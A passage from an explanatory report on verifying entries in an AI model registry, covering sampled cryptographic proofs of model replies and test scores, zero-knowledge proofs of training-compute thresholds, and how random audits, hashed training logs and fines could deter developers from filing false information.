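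Few customers would pay 72 times as much to have every reply proved, but a registry could ask for proofs of a small random sample. Alder Reach would log a hash of each reply when sending it, and officials would later choose which replies it had to prove. Proving one reply in 10,000 would add 0.7% to the computing bill. If Alder Reach used another model for 1% of replies, a sample of 300 would include at least one of those replies 95% of the time.

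The remaining drawback is that the developer must run an exactly reproducible version of the model for everyone. Both systems use whole-number arithmetic because ordinary chips round numbers slightly differently from one run to the next. In large batches, Solberg's version generated text at 79% of the speed of a standard compressed version.

Faster methods provide less certainty. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) describes one in which the developer commits to every intermediate step of the calculation and then reveals only a sample. For a model with 7 billion parameters, committing took 5.8 milliseconds, whereas an older system needed 388 seconds for a full proof. But each check reveals some of the weights, which a developer like Alder Reach would not accept if checks were frequent. Cai and colleagues point instead to trusted hardware, chips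 that certify which software they are running, but this requires trusting the chip's manufacturer.

### Proving what is in the record

A much smaller proof can cover a single number in the record. Suppose the developer of Wren, the model missing from the public list, commits to the model's training compute. The developer can then prove that the committed number is below 10^26 without revealing it, using a standard technique whose proofs are under a kilobyte. If the number was true, the hospital would know that Wren was exempt. Officials who had read the number could tell the hospital the same thing, so the proof is worth the trouble mainly for buyers who don't trust the officials or can't wait for them.

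Proofs can also cover test results. South, Camuto and colleagues (2024) proposed attaching proofs to the scores of models with private weights, so that customers wouldn't have to take the developer's word. But a developer that knows the test questions can still train a model to answer them.

Liang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *zkLLMPoT*, close this gap by having the developer commit to the weights before the auditor chooses the questions. The developer then proves the score. For a model with 13 billion parameters, the parts of the calculation they measured took 131 seconds to prove and less than half a second to check. Frontier models are far larger, and a serious test has thousands of questions, but officials could ask for proofs on a sample of them.

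Despite its name, this method doesn't prove how the developer trained the model. Liang and colleagues explain that proving every step of training is impractical at this scale. One earlier system needed about 15 minutes for each training step of a small image model, and frontier training runs have a huge number of steps. Even if someone could prove training at Sable's lowest overhead, 41 times the original computation, proving Heron's run would take about 10^28 operations.

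Training compute determines who must register, but the finished weights don't reliably reveal it. A developer can train a model of a given size for a short or long time, and can discard failed runs.

### Audits and penalties

*Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (Reuel, Bucknall and colleagues, 2024) treats what a model registry should store and how anyone could verify it as open questions. Since then, researchers have made progress on verifying whether a reply came from a registered model and how that model scores on a test. Someone still has to look at the company's files to check training compute, data sources, security measures and any tests the developer left out.

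| Check | What it can establish | What it can't establish | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certificate and public log | The model is registered and its entry is unchanged | Whether the entry is true | Almost nothing |
| Substitution test | A reseller's replies probably fit the claimed model | Whether the developer itself swapped models | Up to about 16 cents in fees |
| Cryptographic proof of a reply | The committed weights produced it | How the developer trained them | 41 to 94 times the cost of the reply |
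| Audit | Whether filings match logs, invoices and test reports | What the company kept out of its files | Weeks of staff time |

An audit of the factual fields should take much less time than METR's eleven-week study of Anthropic. If it took a quarter as long, auditing ten developers a year would occupy one or two people full time. McKernon and colleagues, citing the US tax authority, warn that public enforcement depends on the number of auditors. This is a much less serious problem when there are ten companies to audit rather than millions of taxpayers.

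Officials can save time by auditing at random, provided the penalty is large enough. A company that cares only about money will file honestly if the expected penalty exceeds what it gains by lying. The expected penalty is the fine multiplied by the chance of an audit and by the chance that the audit finds the lie. Suppose Alder Reach could save $10 million by hiding a failed test. If officials audited it once every five years and would find the lie four times out of five, the expected penalty in any year would be 16% of the fine, so the fine would have to exceed $62.5 million. With an audit every year, it would only have to exceed $12.5 million.

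New York's maximum for a first violation is $1 million, which is too low in either case. A fine of 4% of revenue, the European level that the 2024 proposal mentioned, would be $120 million for a company with $3 billion in revenue. That would deter the lie even with one audit every five years. A company also risks its reputation and customers, so smaller fines may work better than this arithmetic implies.

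Hashes can make these audits harder to cheat. During training, Alder Reach could send the registry a salted hash of each day's computer logs, which would cost almost nothing and reveal nothing. Afterwards, auditors would pick ten days at random and ask for the logs behind those hashes. The company couldn't rewrite the logs after learning which days the auditors had chosen. If it had falsified a fifth of the days, the auditors would have an 89% chance of picking at least one, though they would still have to recognise the false log. They could check the logs against electricity bills and cloud invoices, which come from other companies.

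A training run that Alder Reach never logged would leave no hash to check, so auditors would still need cloud companies' records to find it.
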